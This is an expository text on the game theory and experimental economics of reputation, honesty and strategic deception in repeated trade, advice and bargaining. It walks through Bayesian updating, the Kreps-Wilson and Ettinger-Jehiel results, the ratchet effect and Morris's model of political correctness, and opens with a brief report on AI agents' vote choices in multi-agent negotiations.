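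Many negotiations failed by a single vote. A hard-bargaining honest agent rejected a deal that was good enough for it, hoping for a better one, and the obstructor rejected it too. This happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The honest agent usually rated the obstructor as its least trusted counterpart, but it almost never noted in its written reasoning that the obstructor's certain rejection made its own vote decisive. With guidance, Grok agents more often reasoned that the obstructor would keep blocking and accepted the deal. Gemini agents mostly ignored their trust scores or set them aside when they cast the deciding vote.

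## How a reputation for honesty is built and spent

In the examples so far, the buyer knew from the start that the seller cared only about money, so the buyer learned nothing new about the seller from a lie. The buyer punished a lie by refusing the next job, and the threat of refusal kept the seller honest. Most buyers are less certain about whom they are dealing with. The seller may be someone who never lies or someone who lies whenever lying is profitable, and each claim the buyer can check is evidence of which kind the seller is. An agent's reputation is what others believe about its likely conduct because of its past conduct. In the models below, it is the probability the buyer assigns to the seller being the kind that never lies.

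After a lie comes to light, the seller can apologize and the two parties can agree to call off any punishment, but the buyer still knows that the seller will lie for a gain of 10. If the buyer now expects to lose by trusting the seller, staying away is in its own interest and takes no resolve.

The models usually include honest sellers, who always tell the truth, and strategic sellers, who tell the truth only when it benefits them. Honesty may benefit strategic sellers for a long time, because buyers treat sellers better if they think they are honest.

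### How checked claims change a belief

Suppose that of 100 sellers, 20 are always honest and 80 are strategic, telling the truth half the time. The buyer can check every claim after the deal. After one deal, all 20 honest sellers and 40 of the strategic ones have told the truth, so a seller whose first claim proved true is honest with probability 20/60, or 0.33.

| True claims so far | Honest sellers with this record | Strategic sellers with this record | Belief that the seller is honest | Chance that the next claim is a lie |
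|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 17% |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 10% |

This way of revising a probability is called Bayes' rule. One proven lie reduces the belief that a seller is honest to zero, since honest sellers never lie, and later truths cannot raise it again. The belief falls less if the evidence can be wrong. If an honest seller looks like a liar in one case in twenty, and a strategic seller does in half of all cases, one bad report lowers the belief from 0.67 to 0.17.

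A record of true claims is stronger evidence that a seller is honest when strategic sellers lie more often. If strategic sellers told the truth nine times in ten, four true claims would raise the belief that a seller is honest only from 0.20 to 0.28. If they never lied, the belief would stay at 0.20 however many true claims a seller made.

The buyer's ability to check matters just as much. Suppose strategic sellers lie half the time, only one lie in five is ever exposed, and the buyer otherwise learns nothing. The buyer then needs about thirteen jobs without an exposed lie to reach a belief of 0.50 that the seller is honest, compared with two when the buyer can check everything.

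### A small doubt and a known ending

Suppose again that the buyer has exactly twenty jobs to give out. If both parties know that the seller is strategic, backward induction rules out trust from the first job on. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that slight doubt about whether the seller is strategic is enough to restore it. Their model is about a chain store that wants rivals to think it enjoys price wars, but the same reasoning applies to a seller that wants to look honest.

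Assume that every job offers a chance to lie, that every lie is discovered before the next job, and that the buyer deals only if the truth is at least as likely as a lie. A strategic seller will certainly lie in the twentieth job, so the buyer will go ahead with it only if they think the probability that the seller is honest is at least 0.50.

In the nineteenth job, the buyer will deal if they believe there is at least a 25% chance that the seller is honest. Suppose 25 of 100 sellers are honest and a third of the 75 strategic sellers tell the truth. Then 50 sellers tell the truth altogether, and the buyer is just willing to deal. Half of those 50 are honest, so the buyer's belief rises to 50% for the last job, and the strategic sellers who told the truth have a chance of being trusted again. Each additional job halves the belief the buyer needs, to 12.5% with three jobs left and about one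 in a thousand with ten left. Kreps and Wilson give the same last figure for the chain store, where rivals who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting stay out while more than ten markets remain.

With 20% honest sellers, a strategic seller behaves as follows.

| Job | Chance that a strategic seller with a clean record lies | Belief before the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 0 | 0.20 |
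| 18 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the first seventeen jobs nobody lies, so the buyer learns nothing about whether the seller is strategic. In the seventeenth job it still thinks the odds are four to one that the seller is strategic, but it trusts the seller because it knows that a strategic seller wants to keep its record clean. In the last two jobs the buyer is indifferent between trusting and refusing, and sometimes refuses. The risk of refusal tempts some strategic sellers to lie earlier.

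The doubt makes up for the missing future at the end of the series, but not for impatience. Kreps and Wilson also let the store discount later earnings. If a fight costs 1 and a market without a rival is worth *a*, a store that only pretends to enjoy fighting gives in to the first challenge when the weight it puts on the future is below 1/(1 + *a*). Replacing the cost of the fight with the gain from a lie, and the value of the market with the value of being trusted, gives the deterrence condition for lies that are always discovered, with p at zero.

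Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a similar result for a game in which both players are tempted to defect. Suppose each player earns 1 a round when both cooperate and nothing when both defect, while a lone defector earns 1.5 and its victim loses 1. One player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is in fact selfish and ever departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is selfish, both defect from then on, and it earns at most 1.5 over the rest of the series. If it keeps playing tit-for-tat with *n* rounds to go, it can expect at least 0.1 × (*n* − 2) − 5.5, because its partner would gain enough from cooperating with a true tit-for-tat player to take the risk. The second sum is larger whenever more than 72 rounds remain, so in a series of 1,000 rounds the selfish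 player imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 928.

The real number of cooperative rounds should be even higher because, as Kreps and colleagues point out, their bounds are loose. Even if the partner is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, though one would expect it only in the final round.

Not every doubt about a player's motives can sustain cooperation. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether one player prefers mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner. The other player, known to be selfish, will defect in the last round. Even a player who prefers mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate alone, so it defects too, and cooperation unravels as before. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation can last until near the end, but both may also defect throughout. The possibility that a seller is always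 honest is more useful, because such a seller tells the truth whatever the buyer does.

The doubt can also be indirect. The buyer may know that the seller is selfish, as long as the seller isn't sure the buyer knows. The seller then behaves well in the hope of fooling the buyer, and the buyer pretends to be fooled because it benefits from the seller's good behaviour. Kreps and colleagues extend this chain to buyers who know that the seller knows that they know. Cooperation breaks down from the start only if the seller's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

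*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* finds that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation an equilibrium, even when players have no doubts about each other's character.

Doubts about character are partly justified, because a large minority of players in the month-long experiment by Mao and colleagues kept cooperating even though it left them worse off. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory directly in a laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

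### Telling the truth in order to lie later

A strategic seller would stay honest if the future were valuable enough, but some agents would not. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can show that it is reliable only by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services. A secretly hostile informant therefore has a reason to be accurate too. Each true report slightly harms the informant's own cause but makes its next report more credible, and at some point the informant does best to use that credibility to lie.

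*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) retells the case of a waiter called Vincent. When the first guest at a large table ordered, Vincent would say that the dish wasn't good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. Having shown that he was on the guests' side, he would recommend the most expensive wine.

Their experiment modeled this tactic as a game of twenty reports. In each period, a hidden state is randomly set to 0 or 1. The informant sees it and reports 0 or 1, and the receiver then picks any number between 0 and 1, trying to get as close to the state as possible. The receiver then learns the truth. One informant in five is a machine that always reports accurately. The others are hostile and earn the square of the distance between the receiver's number and the truth. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

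A hostile informant can lie in the first period or wait. If receivers reason correctly, lying immediately earns it 0.38. The receiver then knows it is hostile and picks one half in every later period, which earns the informant another 2.00 by the end of the fifth. An informant that waits earns only 0.29 over the first four periods, because the receiver increasingly believes its true reports, but it earns 2.09 by lying in the fifth. Both plans earn 2.38 in total. They have to be equal in equilibrium, because if waiting earned more, all hostile informants would wait and receivers would stop trusting the fifth report. In this equilibrium, 14% of hostile informants should tell the truth four times and then lie.

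After four true reports, a receiver who works all this out believes there is a 65% chance that the informant is a machine and a 35% chance of a lie in the fifth period, up from 8% in the fourth. A simpler receiver might assume that hostile informants lie half the time whatever the stakes. Its beliefs then follow the table for the 100 sellers, and it expects only a 10% chance of a lie in the decisive period. Against that receiver, an informant who waits earns 4.41 and one who lies immediately earns 2.36.

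Ettinger and Jehiel ran 23 sessions with 417 people, most of them students in Paris. In the ten standard sessions, eight people and two machines acted as informants, sending reports to ten receivers. Everybody played five times, with partners redrawn each time. About 28% of the human informants told the truth until the fifth period and then lied, twice the predicted share. Over the first five periods, they earned 3.61 on average, compared with 2.92 for informants who had lied sooner.

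The tactic worked because most receivers didn't treat the decisive fifth period differently. Among those who had heard only true reports, 57% followed the informant at least as closely in each period as in the one before. Only 24% grew more trusting up to the fourth period and then became cautious, and they earned 6.95 over the first five periods, compared with 6.15 for the trusting receivers. In the fifth period, receivers whose informant had told only the truth until then chose, on average, a number that implied a 29% chance of a lie, when the true chance was about one half. Machines made up 20% of informants, and 28% of the others were waiting to lie, so a receiver was slightly more likely to have met a deceiver than a machine.

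Several features of the design favoured deception. Receivers knew that human informants lied in about half their reports, but in the standard sessions nobody told them that these informants wanted to mislead them. The informants also had to send between nine and eleven false reports over the twenty periods, so they could choose when to lie but had little choice about how often. When Ettinger and Jehiel ended the game after the fifth period and dropped this requirement, only 5% of informants used the tactic. Neither of the theories considered in their paper explains why. When the decisive period counted ten times as much as the others, 19% used the tactic, although a rational informant should then use it more often.

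Experience helped receivers, especially if they knew what the informants wanted. In sessions where they did, informants who waited to lie earned clearly more than those who used other tactics in the first two plays, but no more in the last three. In the last two plays of those sessions, 60% of the receivers who had been deceived this way before became cautious in the decisive period, compared with 17% of those who had not.

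A buyer about to place its largest order learns nothing about whether a seller is honest by nature from small jobs in which it knows the prospect of later business would keep even a strategic seller honest. If the buyer initially puts the probability that the seller is honest by nature at 0.20, it should still put it at 0.20 after a hundred such jobs. It can learn more from a past occasion when lying would have left the seller better off and the seller told the truth anyway.

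### Starting small

Buyers often try out a new supplier with a small order and increase the size if all goes well. This makes sense because the prospect of larger orders gives the seller a reason to be honest on the earlier ones, even though its record is little guide to how it will behave on the last and largest. Suppose one lie in five is discovered, so the seller needs a δ of at least 0.67 to stay honest, but its δ is only 0.60. If each order is 20% larger than the last, the next order is worth 1.2 × 0.60, or 0.72, times as much to the seller as the current one. That is above 0.67, so the seller has reason to be honest for as long as it expects the growth to continue.

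Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, asked how quickly the stakes should rise. In their model, the party with doubtful motives is the one that acts on information, not the one that provides it. For instance, a manufacturer that knows the state of demand advises a retailer on prices, and the retailer may share the manufacturer's aims or be biased towards other prices. Each party loses more the further a decision is from its ideal, and doubling the distance more than doubles the loss. A biased retailer that follows its own preference reveals its bias and gets no useful advice again. The manufacturer decides how much of the total business to put at stake in each round.

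When the possible bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor, both parties do best by starting with small stakes and raising them. The stakes rise just fast enough that, in every round, a biased retailer is indifferent between betraying the manufacturer now and waiting to do so when the stakes are higher. The worse the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first stake and the faster the growth. Both parties also prefer to spread the business over as many rounds as possible.

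Suppose there are four rounds, only one retailer in sixteen is loyal, and a biased retailer's ideal decision is as far from the right one as the two possible right decisions are from each other. The stakes then have to quadruple each round, in the proportions 1, 4, 16 and 64. A biased retailer that stays loyal for one more round gives up an amount equal to the current stake. It gains the same amount from good advice in the next round, which is worth a quarter of that round's stake. In each round, half of the remaining retailers betray the manufacturer. Of the fifteen biased ones, eight do so at the smallest stake, four at the next, two at the third, and one at the largest. The reputation of those still in the game doubles each time, from 1/16 in the first round to 1/2 in the last.

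The manufacturer still faces even odds of betrayal in the round that matters most, but most of the disloyal retailers dropped out when little was at stake, and it could speak truthfully throughout. A single early test that exposed every biased retailer at once would be worse for the manufacturer. If every biased retailer were going to betray it in the first round, honest advice in that round would be too risky, and afterwards only the few loyal retailers would be left to advise. Losing the biased retailers matters because, in this model, even they make better decisions for the manufacturer with information than without it.

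### A reputation for keeping one's word

A seller that builds a reputation for one kind of conduct, such as always delivering top quality, is committed to that conduct even when the cost is ruinous. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a more flexible reputation, for doing whatever one has announced. Its opening example is the investment bank First Boston, which in the early 1990s paid lower bonuses than it had promised and lost more than a dozen managing directors as a result.

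In their main example, a firm sells to a long line of customers who each buy once. Its cost of producing high quality changes from period to period, and only the firm sees it. A trusting customer gains 2 from high quality and loses 2 from low quality. When the firm sells high quality to a trusting customer, it earns 1 if the cost is low and loses 1 if the cost is high. When it sells low quality to a trusting customer, it earns 2 whatever the cost. A customer who doesn't trust the firm gets 0, and the firm also gets 0 if it then delivers low quality.

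Suppose that the cost is low three quarters of the time. For a firm known for always producing high quality, low-cost periods add 0.75 to average earnings and high-cost periods subtract 0.25, leaving 0.50. A firm known for keeping its word can announce high quality when the cost is low and low quality when it is high. Customers buy only when it announces high quality, so it earns 0.75 on average.

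The honest firm in this model chooses its announcements for profit but always does what it has announced, while the opportunistic firm can announce one thing and do another. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm may earn nothing here, rather than 0.75, however long it keeps its word. Suppose customers think that only an opportunistic firm would announce high quality. An honest firm then avoids that announcement, because customers would distrust it and not buy. It announces low quality and delivers it instead, so customers stay away even though it has always kept its word, and nothing happens to correct their belief.

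A little uncertainty about what the firm can produce rules this out. Suppose that in each period there is a 1% chance that the firm can produce only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is visiting, and a 1% chance that it can produce only low quality, perhaps because a key worker is ill. An honest firm then sometimes has to announce high quality, so announcing it no longer proves that the firm is dishonest. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient enough firm of either kind earns at least about 0.725 in every equilibrium, and that this lower bound approaches 0.75 as the chance of such constraints shrinks.

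The proof works because customers cannot stay wrongly suspicious forever. They refuse to buy only if they think the firm is more likely than not to break its promise. If it keeps the promise anyway, their belief in its honesty at least doubles, leaving aside any effect of the announcement itself. A belief that starts at 1% reaches at least 64% after six such surprises, and customers then have no reason to refuse. The announcement can lower the belief before the outcome raises it, but only to a limited extent if every announcement is sometimes the only honest one. The number of bad periods therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the firm stays in business, and a patient firm can accept them.

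The result holds when customers know whether the firm kept its word but forget most of what it promised. The proof fails if they can study every past announcement and action in full, although Fudenberg and colleagues don't know whether the firm would then do badly. They think the assumption of limited memory suits markets without good records, where the news that a trader broke its word spreads further than the details.

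Negotiators also make claims about facts, and one extension covers these. The firm now chooses how much effort to make, privately sees the resulting quality, and tells the customer what it is. Later customers learn whether the claim was true. If any level of effort can produce any level of quality, a patient firm again gets nearly the best payoff it could get by committing in advance. If effort determines quality exactly, there is again an equilibrium in which nobody believes a claim of high quality.

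A seller may also be able to erase parts of its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) finds that a patient, opportunistic seller still builds a reputation even if it could cheat and then delete the evidence at little cost. Deleting evidence shortens the record, and customers who think some sellers are honest by nature see a long record as a sign of honesty.

### Honest only part of the time

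A patient agent doesn't always do best by being fully honest. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, gives estate agents as an example of experts who gain from misleading their clients. Suppose 30 of every 100 houses are worth buying. A client gains 1 from a good house and loses 1 on a bad one, and the agent earns 1 for every sale. If the agent recommends only the good houses, it makes 30 sales. If it recommends every house, it makes none, because clients would lose on average by following its advice and so ignore it. If it recommends all 30 good houses and 30 of the 70 bad ones, clients break even on average, so they are just willing to follow its advice, and it makes 60 sales.

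The agent has difficulty proving that it lies no more than this. A client who learns that an earlier recommendation was false can't tell whether the agent was keeping to its 30 in 70 or has started to recommend every house. As with other kinds of imperfect monitoring, clients have to punish lies anyway, and the agent loses what it would have earned from partial honesty. If everyone knows how willing the agent is to lie for a sale, it can never average more than the 0.30 per house that full honesty brings, however patient it is.

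Three lines of work describe ways round this limit. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) summarises one, by Best and Quigley, in which the agent looks at a coin under a cup before each recommendation and lies only if the coin permits it. The current client can't see the coin, but later clients learn how it landed, so they can punish the agent for just the lies that the coin didn't permit. The agent would always like to say that the coin permitted its lie, so a record-keeper it can't influence has to report truthfully how the coin landed.

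Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti instead suppose that clients think the agent might be a type that always mixes truth and lies in the most profitable proportion. A patient agent can then earn nearly as much by imitating that type. The reasoning is the same as for the always-honest seller, except that the type worth imitating here lies some of the time.

Pei's main model requires neither the coin nor an agent who acts out of habit. Every agent in it would lie for a sale if clients believed the lie, but agents differ in how much lying troubles them, and clients can't see this. The discomfort of a lie can be measured as a share of the commission. If it is 0.5 for the most scrupulous agents, a patient agent without scruples can average up to 0.49 per house. If it is 0.9, that figure rises to 0.58, near the maximum of 0.60. The most scrupulous agents can't average more than the 0.30 that honesty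 earns, because there is nobody more trustworthy for them to imitate.

In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the most honest agents lie occasionally, though less often than the others. A proven lie therefore lowers an agent's reputation by a limited amount, rather than to zero as it did with the 100 sellers. The agent can lie and lose some of its reputation, tell the truth for a while to restore it, and then lie again.

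Agents who would never lie for a commission can undermine this arrangement. If clients think a few such agents exist, agents with strong but not absolute scruples can earn the full reward for honesty by copying them, and will accept nothing less. They therefore lie less often, which leaves an unscrupulous agent fewer chances to lie without standing out. Pei shows that if agents can only make recommendations, and the most scrupulous ones find lying painful enough, unscrupulous agents can no longer reach the best payoff from partial honesty. This limit disappears if agents can also declare at the outset whether they are ethical. There are then equilibria in which the ethical agents say so and tell the truth, while the others admit they are not ethical and keep mixing truth with lies.

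## When meeting again makes lying more attractive

In the running example, costs vary independently from job to job, so a seller that admits its cost is low on one job reveals nothing about its cost on the next. Suppose instead that every job costs the seller 40, and the buyer initially thinks the cost might be 60. If the seller admits to 40, it gets the midpoint price of 70 for the first job. The buyer then knows that the seller would rather work for any price above 40 than lose the job, and if the seller has no other customers, the buyer may be able to hold the price of later jobs to 50.

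After one honest statement, the seller then earns 20 less on every later job than it would have if the buyer had kept to the midpoint. With δ at 0.9, the present value of that loss is 180. The seller loses more by telling the truth when the relationship is longer.

### The ratchet effect

A seller that claims 60 every time gains 40 per job until the buyer finds out. If the buyer then leaves for good, the lowest δ at which the seller does better by being honest is as follows.

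| Share of false claims found out | Buyer keeps paying an honest seller 70 | Buyer pays an honest seller 50 after the first job |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One in five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The buyer also has less reason to leave than before. Now that it knows the cost is 40, it can stay, pay 50 per job and gain 50 on each. If it stays, an exposed liar earns as much as an honest seller, so no δ is high enough to deter the lie.

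Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance tightens the terms and nothing loosens them again. The idea comes from central planning, where factories held back output so that the planner would not demand more the next year. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who sets a factory's bonus scheme twice and cannot commit to the second scheme in advance. Only the factory knows whether its productivity is high or low. A productive factory earns more when the planner thinks low productivity is more likely, so it is tempted to produce less in the first period. The planner may still get it to reveal its productivity, but perhaps only by starting with a scheme that would be a mistake in a one-off deal, usually one with a higher bonus per unit.

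Repeated trade can give a buyer a reason to hide how much it values a good. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a buyer whose valuation gradually becomes known as trade continues. Suppose half of a machine's possible renters value it at 100 a month and half at 40. An owner that could commit to one price would charge 100 and earn an average of 50 a month, compared with 40 if it charged everyone 40. But a renter who pays 100 gains nothing, now or later. If that renter instead refuses for a month, the owner may think the renter can pay only 40 and lower the price to 40, leaving the renter 60 a month better off.

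In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a page of lecture notes on the model, Liang explains that this lowers the owner's profit only if the owner can recognise its customers. An owner that can't tell them apart can't reward a refusal with a personal discount, so renters have no reason to pretend. The threat of lost business requires recognition, but here recognition also gives renters a reason to pretend.

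Patience doesn't help either. In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm deals repeatedly with a worker who alone knows how productive he is, and the firm can commit only to short contracts. When both are extremely patient and the firm initially thinks high productivity unlikely, it offers a contract that suits either kind of worker and never learns which kind it has. If it initially thinks high productivity likely, it gets rid of the unproductive worker at the start.

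The buyer could remedy this by promising not to use what it learns. It would gain by making the promise, since trading at the midpoint with an honest seller leaves it 30 a job, compared with only 20 from a seller that always claims 60. But it would also gain by breaking the promise once it knew the seller's cost, so the promise has to be binding. A long contract at 70 would be enough, because the seller would never agree to reopen it. Commitment is harder for the owner of the machine. If a contract excludes the renters who can pay only 40, both sides gain by replacing it and trading at 40, and renters who could pay 100 will wait for that to happen. Weaker commitments may be enough in some cases. Laffont and Tirole (1988) discuss a model by Baron and Besanko in which a regulator is bound only to treat a firm fairly in the second period, and firms with different costs can then reveal them in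 the first, which they can't do without any commitment.

Paying the seller to admit a low cost works less well. With δ at 0.9, a seller that admits its cost is 40 earns 120 over the relationship, while one that successfully pretends its cost is 60 earns 400, so the buyer would have to pay a bonus of at least 280. A seller whose cost really is 60 could then "take the money and run", as economists call it, by claiming a cost of 40, collecting the bonus and the price of 70, doing one job and leaving with 290. Honest dealing would have earned it only 200.

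The problem disappears if each deal involves fresh private information, as in the original example, because learning the cost of one job does not help the buyer bargain over the next. It is also much smaller when costs persist only for a while. If there is a 50% chance that a cost of 40 carries over to the next job, and the buyer can see when it has changed, the loss from one honest admission falls from 180 to 16.

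Drawing a fresh cost for each job does not fully remove the incentive to lie, however, because a seller may also want to hide how often its jobs are cheap. If the buyer plans to use the first twenty jobs to set a flat price, or a quota of the kind Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed, every honest claim of 40 in those jobs worsens the seller's later terms.

### Why it can pay to seem stubborn

Suppose now that the buyer names the price of each job and the seller can only accept or refuse. The seller's cost is again always 40, and the buyer again thinks it might be 60. If the seller accepts a price under 60, it reveals that its cost is 40, and the buyer will offer barely more than 40 afterwards. The seller then earns less than 20 on this job and almost nothing on later ones. If refusing persuades the buyer to pay 60 from the next job onwards, the seller earns 20 on every later job. In a long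 series, this is worth 20δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 20 whenever δ is above 0.5.

*Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993) proves a similar result for a series of negotiations with a known end. If the seller's discount factor is above 0.5, it can credibly threaten to refuse any price below the highest cost it might have until very near the end. These refusals mislead the buyer about the seller's cost even if the seller says nothing about it.

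The advantage extends beyond costs. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, considered games in which the strategy a player would most like to commit to holds the other player to the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. If there is any chance that the first player is a type that always plays that strategy, and the first player is patient enough, then in every equilibrium it earns at least about what the commitment would have earned it. So where the folk theorem leaves the outcome open, even a small chance that the first player is committed favours the outcome in which it is tough.

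Both bargainers may try this. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), two parties divide a surplus, and each has some chance of being a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. An ordinary bargainer can make the same demand and wait for the other to give in. When offers are frequent, the first to show any flexibility ends up accepting the other's demand almost immediately, so neither party wants to be truthful about the least it would take.

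Suppose two bargainers each demand 60% of the surplus, discount the future at 5% a week, and have a 1% chance of being truly stubborn. In equilibrium, each has about a 10% chance of giving in each week, and after 46 weeks only the truly stubborn still hold out. An ordinary bargainer expects to end up with 40%, and delay wastes roughly a fifth of the surplus. If one bargainer's chance of being stubborn rises to 10%, the other gives in immediately nine times out of ten, and the first bargainer's expected share rises to 58%.

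The delay depends on a real chance that a party is stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that as that chance goes to zero, the parties settle without delay. If many different stubborn demands are possible, the more patient party still does better. A bargainer that discounts the future half as fast as its counterpart gets two thirds of the surplus.

### What a tough reputation costs

These models have one price or one surplus to divide, and everybody knows its size. Most business negotiations cover several issues, and the parties can enlarge the surplus by learning what each cares about most. A reputation for toughness discourages the other side from revealing its priorities.

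In Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan's *Tough guys finish last* (2002), relative novices negotiated by email with more experienced people. The researchers told half of the novices that their counterparts were experts in claiming value for themselves. The description was made up, but those novices judged their counterparts' intentions more harshly, bargained harder and made less effort to find trades that would benefit both sides, and their pairs' joint gains were lower. Experienced negotiators generally took more for themselves than the novices did, but they lost this advantage when they had the tough reputation.

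According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Tinsley and O'Connor also found that negotiators with a tough reputation did worse than unknown ones, while those known for effective collaboration did better than either. INSEAD Knowledge describes later work by Schneider, Tinsley and Cambria in which people withheld information about their needs and priorities from a counterpart they believed was competitive. They shared more with one they believed was cooperative, and generally did not try to exploit that person.

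The same researchers studied how more than 700 lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee rated their peers. Respondents rated 72% of the lawyers they saw as true problem-solvers as effective, and 75% of those they saw as unethical and adversarial as ineffective. The same people judged both character and effectiveness, so these ratings may partly reflect dislike of opponents who drove a hard bargain.

The laboratory results are better evidence of cause and effect because the experiments assigned reputations at random. But participants had not earned their reputations and could not profit from them in later deals. The results show a drawback of seeming stubborn that the models leave out, and it should be largest when a deal has many issues. A seller that repeatedly negotiates only over price needs little information from the buyer and could still gain by seeming stubborn.

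### A program that reveals a little at a time

A negotiator can also avoid giving too much away by staying silent or disclosing its information in stages. *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2013) presents MERN, a program that makes this choice. In one of the paper's motivating examples, two airlines negotiate over shared seats. If one discloses that its flight is nearly empty, the other can move overbooked passengers onto it, but can also demand a lower price.

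MERN played a board game with people. Each player held 16 coloured chips, hidden from the other, and needed particular colours to reach a goal square worth 60 points. Neither could reach it without trading. In each of up to five rounds, both players first chose which chips to show. One then proposed an exchange, and the other could accept it or make a counteroffer. Players could offer only chips they had shown, so trading required some disclosure. Unused chips were worth 5 points each, so players had a reason not to give too many away.

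The program used data from earlier games to predict what people would reveal, propose and accept. It then compared its options by looking two moves ahead and estimating its final score from there.

| | MERN and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 102 for MERN, 86 for the person | 64 each |
| Average joint score | 188 | 127 |

MERN revealed its chips gradually and bargained hard. In the first four rounds, its average proposal would have left it 33 points ahead of the person. In the fifth, it offered deals that put the person 43 points ahead. People accepted 19% of its individual proposals, compared with 36% of those from other people. But in games where MERN turned down people's early proposals, they accepted its demanding ones 88% of the time.

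So MERN, a hard bargainer, raised the joint score, unlike the negotiators with tough reputations. The people facing MERN had no warning about its style. 78% of its proposals were efficient, compared with only 17% of the proposals people made to each other. A proposal was efficient if no other exchange would have made one player better off without hurting the other. The comparison is based on 24 games with MERN and 15 between people.

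The rules prevented players from showing chips they didn't have. Each person played only one game, so MERN didn't need to account for people remembering its tactics in the next. Peled and colleagues therefore tested how to time honest disclosures within one negotiation, where the other side can exploit what it has learned in later rounds. The timing also had to suit the number of rounds. In a two-round version, MERN averaged 64 points with its original predictions and 84 after the researchers recalculated them from two-round segments of the same data.

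### Lying in order to look honest

A seller with no wish to deceive can still have a reason to lie if the truth would make it look dishonest. Suppose that, in the original example with fresh costs for each job, the surveyor checks every claim of 60 and wrongly reports an overcharge one time in ten. If the buyer leaves for good after one bad report and δ is 0.9, the relationship is worth 172 to an honest seller. A seller that claims 40 for every job, even those that cost it 60, never faces the surveyor and averages 20 a job, which makes the relationship worth 200. The harsh punishment therefore makes understating costs more profitable than honesty.

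If the buyer skips only one job after a bad report, the seller's expected loss from each honest claim of 60 is about 2. Understating the cost would lose the seller 10, so the seller does better by telling the truth.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found the same temptation in an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, only so that her honest advice will count later.

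Suppose a buyer asks an adviser whether a supplier's claimed costs are genuine or inflated. Both are equally likely beforehand, and the adviser's reading of the evidence is right nine times in ten. Half of all advisers are unbiased, meaning they share the buyer's aims. The other half secretly favour the supplier and always call the costs genuine, because they care mainly about the present deal. If every unbiased adviser reports honestly, the buyer's belief that the adviser is unbiased starts at 50% and changes as follows.

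| Advice | What the buyer later learns | Belief that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | Either | 100% |
| Genuine | The costs were genuine | 47% |
| Genuine | The costs were inflated | 9% |

An adviser who says the costs are genuine loses credibility even when they turn out to be, because a biased adviser would have said the same. Saying the costs are inflated removes all suspicion of bias, even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

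Suppose the buyer chooses a number from 0 to 1, equal to the probability that the costs are genuine, and both the buyer and the unbiased adviser lose the square of its distance from the truth. An unbiased adviser who thinks the costs are genuine expects to lose 0.16 by saying so and 0.73 by calling them inflated, so lying adds 0.57 to the expected loss now. In the next decision, the expected loss is 0.13 after honest advice and 0.09 after the lie, because the buyer will then trust the adviser fully. Lying is worthwhile if the next decision matters at least 14 times as much as this one.

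If unbiased advisers always call costs inflated, the buyer can no longer learn anything from that advice. Saying the costs are genuine then marks an adviser as biased, so biased advisers stop saying it. Morris proves that when the unbiased adviser cares enough about later decisions, and so about being distinguished from biased advisers, the only equilibrium is one in which the buyer learns nothing from the first piece of advice, including whether the adviser is biased.

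In this model, concern for reputation also leads biased advisers to give less biased advice, and it can help the buyer learn whom to trust. Either benefit may outweigh the distortion, depending on the model's parameters. The buyer could remove the distortion by committing to ignore the first piece of advice when judging the adviser later, but it would lose both benefits. The distortion does not always run in the same direction. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to protect their reputations.

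In Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), the wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. Their example is a car mechanic who alone can tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up, which are equally likely. The motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. One mechanic in five is crooked and always replaces the engine, while the rest want to do the right repair. Each new motorist sees which repairs the mechanic has done before but not which were needed.

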